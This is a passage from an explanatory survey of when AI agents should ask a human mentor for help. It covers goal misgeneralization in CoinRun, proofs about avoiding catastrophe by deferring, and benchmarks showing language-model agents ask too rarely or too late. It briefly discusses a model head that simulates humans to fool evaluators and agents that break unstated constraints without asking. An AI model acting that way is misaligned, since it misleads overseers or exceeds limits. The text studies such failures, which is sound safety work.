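| From the most uncertain source | 67 | 106 | 427 |
| Equally from all sources | 257 | 360 | Not reached |
| The most uncertain pictures | 350 | 736 | Not reached |
| At random | Not reached | Not reached | Not reached |

On tumour images from five hospitals, the method needed 66 labels to reach 90% accuracy on the worst hospital, while choosing the most uncertain images needed 370. Its advantage shrank when each source contained a mix of both kinds of image.

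Two heads could avoid the problem without information about sources, because a bird head and a background head disagree about the waterbird on land. But this only works if training has produced both heads. If it has produced only background heads, a source full of unfamiliar pictures may still stand out.

*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen et al., 2024) found a related problem in CoinRun, using the same kinds of training and test levels as Langosco and colleagues. When the agent asked for help in a test level, an expert agent trained on such levels chose the next action for it. Five rules for when to ask were based on the agent's uncertainty about which action to take, such as asking when its preferred move had a low probability. All five helped, but the agent mostly asked after it had reached the far wall, when it had already passed the coin.

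Triggers based on unusual observations did better, especially when they used the agent's internal features instead of the raw screen. But they only matched asking at random moments, and the uncertainty triggers did clearly worse than random. Asking at random probably worked well because many of the questions came early in the level.

To see how much better a trigger could be, Trinh and colleagues trained two controllers on the test levels, which a developer usually could not do. Both far outperformed every other method. The controller that received the screen image asked in 11.4% of steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The one that received only the agent's internal features asked more often when the coin was absent than when it was present, and had learned to ask near ledges. They infer that the agent's features did not represent the coin at all. That may be slightly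 too strong, since Langosco and colleagues' agents missed the coin a little less often than an agent that could not detect it would have.

The experiments did not include rival heads, but the result suggests a possible problem for designs in which several heads share one body. If the body has discarded information about the coin, no head can use it, so the diversity loss has to change the body as well as the heads.

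A larger comparison found no generally reliable way to decide when to ask for help. Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, tested 23 methods in 19 environments. They subtracted a penalty for each step that the expert controlled. The largest penalty equaled the expert's average reward per step, so at that setting an agent that always deferred scored about zero. No method was consistently best, and all performed substantially worse than a controller trained on the test conditions.

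### Asking often enough to avoid a catastrophe

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) proves that in the worst case, an agent will almost certainly cause a catastrophe eventually unless it keeps asking its mentor for help at a steady rate. This is true even if the mentor would never cause one.

Their proof divides the possible situations into many sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other is slightly risky, and an answer about one section reveals nothing about the rest. With 10,000 sections, a wrong action might carry an average risk of only 1 in 40,000. But an agent that guesses in nearly all of them will make about 500,000 wrong choices in a million decisions, so its chance of avoiding a catastrophe is about 4 in a million.

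The outlook is much better if the mentor's behaviour follows a learnable pattern and the agent knows a set of candidate policies that includes it. Plaut and colleagues' algorithm then works as follows:

1. With a small probability at each step, the agent asks the mentor what to do and reduces the weight of every candidate that would have acted differently.
2. It picks a candidate policy, usually at random in proportion to the weights, and looks at the action this policy proposes.
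3. It finds the most similar earlier situation in which the mentor took that action. If even this one is too different, the agent asks the mentor, does what the mentor does and remembers the case.
4. Otherwise it takes the proposed action.

The random questions in the first step work as selection queries, and the third step triggers handovers. The weights limit how many mistakes the agent makes, and the similarity check limits how bad each one can be, assuming that an action the mentor chose in a similar situation is nearly as good in the current one. As the agent gains experience, its total risk relative to the mentor's and its rate of asking both approach zero.

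Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extended the guarantee to agents that must also earn reward in a world where some actions are irreversible. The number of questions grows with the number of steps T as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. Ignoring constant factors, a million steps would require about 32,000 questions with one dimension but more than 500,000 with ten. Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm is not ready for practical use. It also needs a perfect measure of similarity between situations, and pixel differences would be a poor one in CoinRun, where a misplaced coin changes only a few pixels.

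### Errors that every head shares

Disagreement cannot reveal an error that every head shares. The similarity check can help because it can trigger a question even when all the heads agree. Random checks can also help, but they are slow to find rare errors. If the heads share an error that affects 1% of cases, it takes 299 random labels to have a 95% chance of including at least one of those cases.

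Language-model agents show a similar pattern when their instructions leave something out. For *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote complete instructions for 48 computer tasks, then made the goal, context or constraints vague or removed them. They ran five models with four harnesses, the software that manages a model's tools and context.

| Instructions | Finished the task | Obeyed the constraints | Did both | Estimate if someone had answered the agents' questions |
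|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | – |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 3.2% |

The agents had not been told the constraints, so the 4.7% is not in itself a failure of reasoning. The last column is more informative. When the goal was missing, answers to the agents' questions would have helped a good deal, because agents that could not proceed sometimes asked. When the constraints were missing, the agents could finish the task without noticing anything wrong, and they rarely asked a question that would have prevented the violation.

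A designer could therefore require the agent to ask before taking certain kinds of action, such as opening a file that may be private, no matter how confident it is. This helps only with dangers the designer has thought of.

### Too many questions, or too few

Heads can also disagree about things that nobody cares about, and an agent that asks about all of them will exhaust the person. The rule based on G removes many of these questions because it ignores disagreements that do not affect the decision. Selection queries also help, because one query can settle a conflict that comes up in 100 tasks, whereas handovers might interrupt the person 100 times. If the person says a difference does not matter, the agent should store that answer too.

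In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) scored language-model agents on both failing to ask for necessary facts and asking irrelevant questions. They hid three to five necessary facts in each programming or database task. An agent could ask for these facts, but a simulated person answered only questions about one of them. The score is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of questions that were relevant) and recall (the share of hidden facts that the agent obtained). An agent that obtains 80% of the facts with 50 questions, of which 8% are relevant, scores only 14.5%.

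The models from early 2026 mostly asked too few questions. On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 90.7% within three attempts when it had all the facts, but 39.3% when it had to ask for them. GPT-5.4 fell from 86.0% to 17.3% and obtained only 22.7% of the hidden facts. Gemini 3.1 Pro obtained 59.2% of them, but only 35.6% of its questions were relevant.

Asking everything at the start would not have worked. When Claude Opus 4.6 saw only the task description and could not explore the database, its recall fell from 61% to 11%, because many of the gaps became clear only during the work.

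Training on a version of this score improved a 32-billion-parameter model's questions and results, and the gains carried over between the two kinds of task. But computing the score requires a list of the facts that are actually missing, which a developer usually has only in a benchmark. *LHAW* (2026) also measures how much performance improves per question asked, which a developer could use to check whether an agent's questions are mostly trivial.

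### Cases the person cannot judge

In the diamond-in-the-vault example, the heads disagree about exactly the videos that would fool a person. Asking a person about one of these videos is worse than not asking, because their answer will favour the human simulator over the direct translator.

The agent could instead look for an easier example on which the same two heads disagree, such as a clumsy fake that anyone would recognise. It would then have to rank examples by how reliably a person can judge them as well as by how much the heads differ. This approach also assumes that the head that detects clumsy fakes will detect good ones, which the easy example cannot show.

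Another option is to ask what to do instead of what is true. A guard who cannot tell whether the diamond is real may still know that it is safe to keep the vault shut until someone inspects it. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) describes an agent that needs only this kind of help. Its real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but it believes a terrible reward of −L is possible. Once it has come to expect high rewards, an unfamiliar plan can improve them only slightly but could lead to a large loss. The agent hands control to a mentor whenever its predicted value falls to −1 or below. If L is 100 and the agent otherwise expects the maximum reward, this happens when it assigns a probability of about 2% to permanent disaster.

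Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent eventually does about as well as its best mentor while using mentors less and less often. They also prove that the agent's own policy will not cause any event that a sufficiently simple program could recognise unless a mentor has already caused such an event. The mentor therefore has to know a safe action but does not have to recognise every dangerous one.

The agent is an idealisation that no computer could run exactly, and its guarantee holds only if the true environment is among the models it considers. The guarantee also depends on the mentors acting safely, and a mentor who is misled might not, as when a guard trusts a tampered camera and opens the vault.

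### While the answer is pending

In both Plaut's and Ebtekar's proofs, the mentor responds before the agent has to act. Real people may take minutes or hours, and pausing is not always safe. For example, it is dangerous for a self-driving car to stop in a fast lane to ask a question.

While it waits for an answer, an agent can often do something useful that is acceptable under every head. Suppose each step of waiting at the ledge reduces the reward by 0.01. If the agent waits n steps for the answer and then takes the best route, it gets 0.95 − 0.01n on average. If it sends the question and sets off along the slow route, it gets 0.9, as long as the answer arrives before the fork. Setting off is better if the answer takes more than five steps. The auxiliary-goal penalty favors this kind of route because it discourages actions that would make the answer useless.

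Asking early also helps, because by the middle of a task an agent may already have done things that the answer would have ruled out. Language-model agents have tended to ask late. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) gave three models incomplete office tasks and a tool for asking the user. GPT-5.2 asked at least once in 52% of sessions, and its first question came on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23% of sessions, on average halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked.

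An agent can also give up too soon. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) distinguishes two errors a coding agent can make when it meets an obstacle. One is to keep trying after there is enough evidence that it cannot get past the obstacle. The other is to hand over before collecting that evidence, or when it could still have fixed the problem itself.

If the agent reaches a point where its goals require different actions before it gets an answer, it has to give up one of the goals or stand still, and its heads' outputs don't show which option is least bad. The designers need to choose a default beforehand for each kind of situation. A car might pull over at the next safe place, and a program that edits files might work on a copy.
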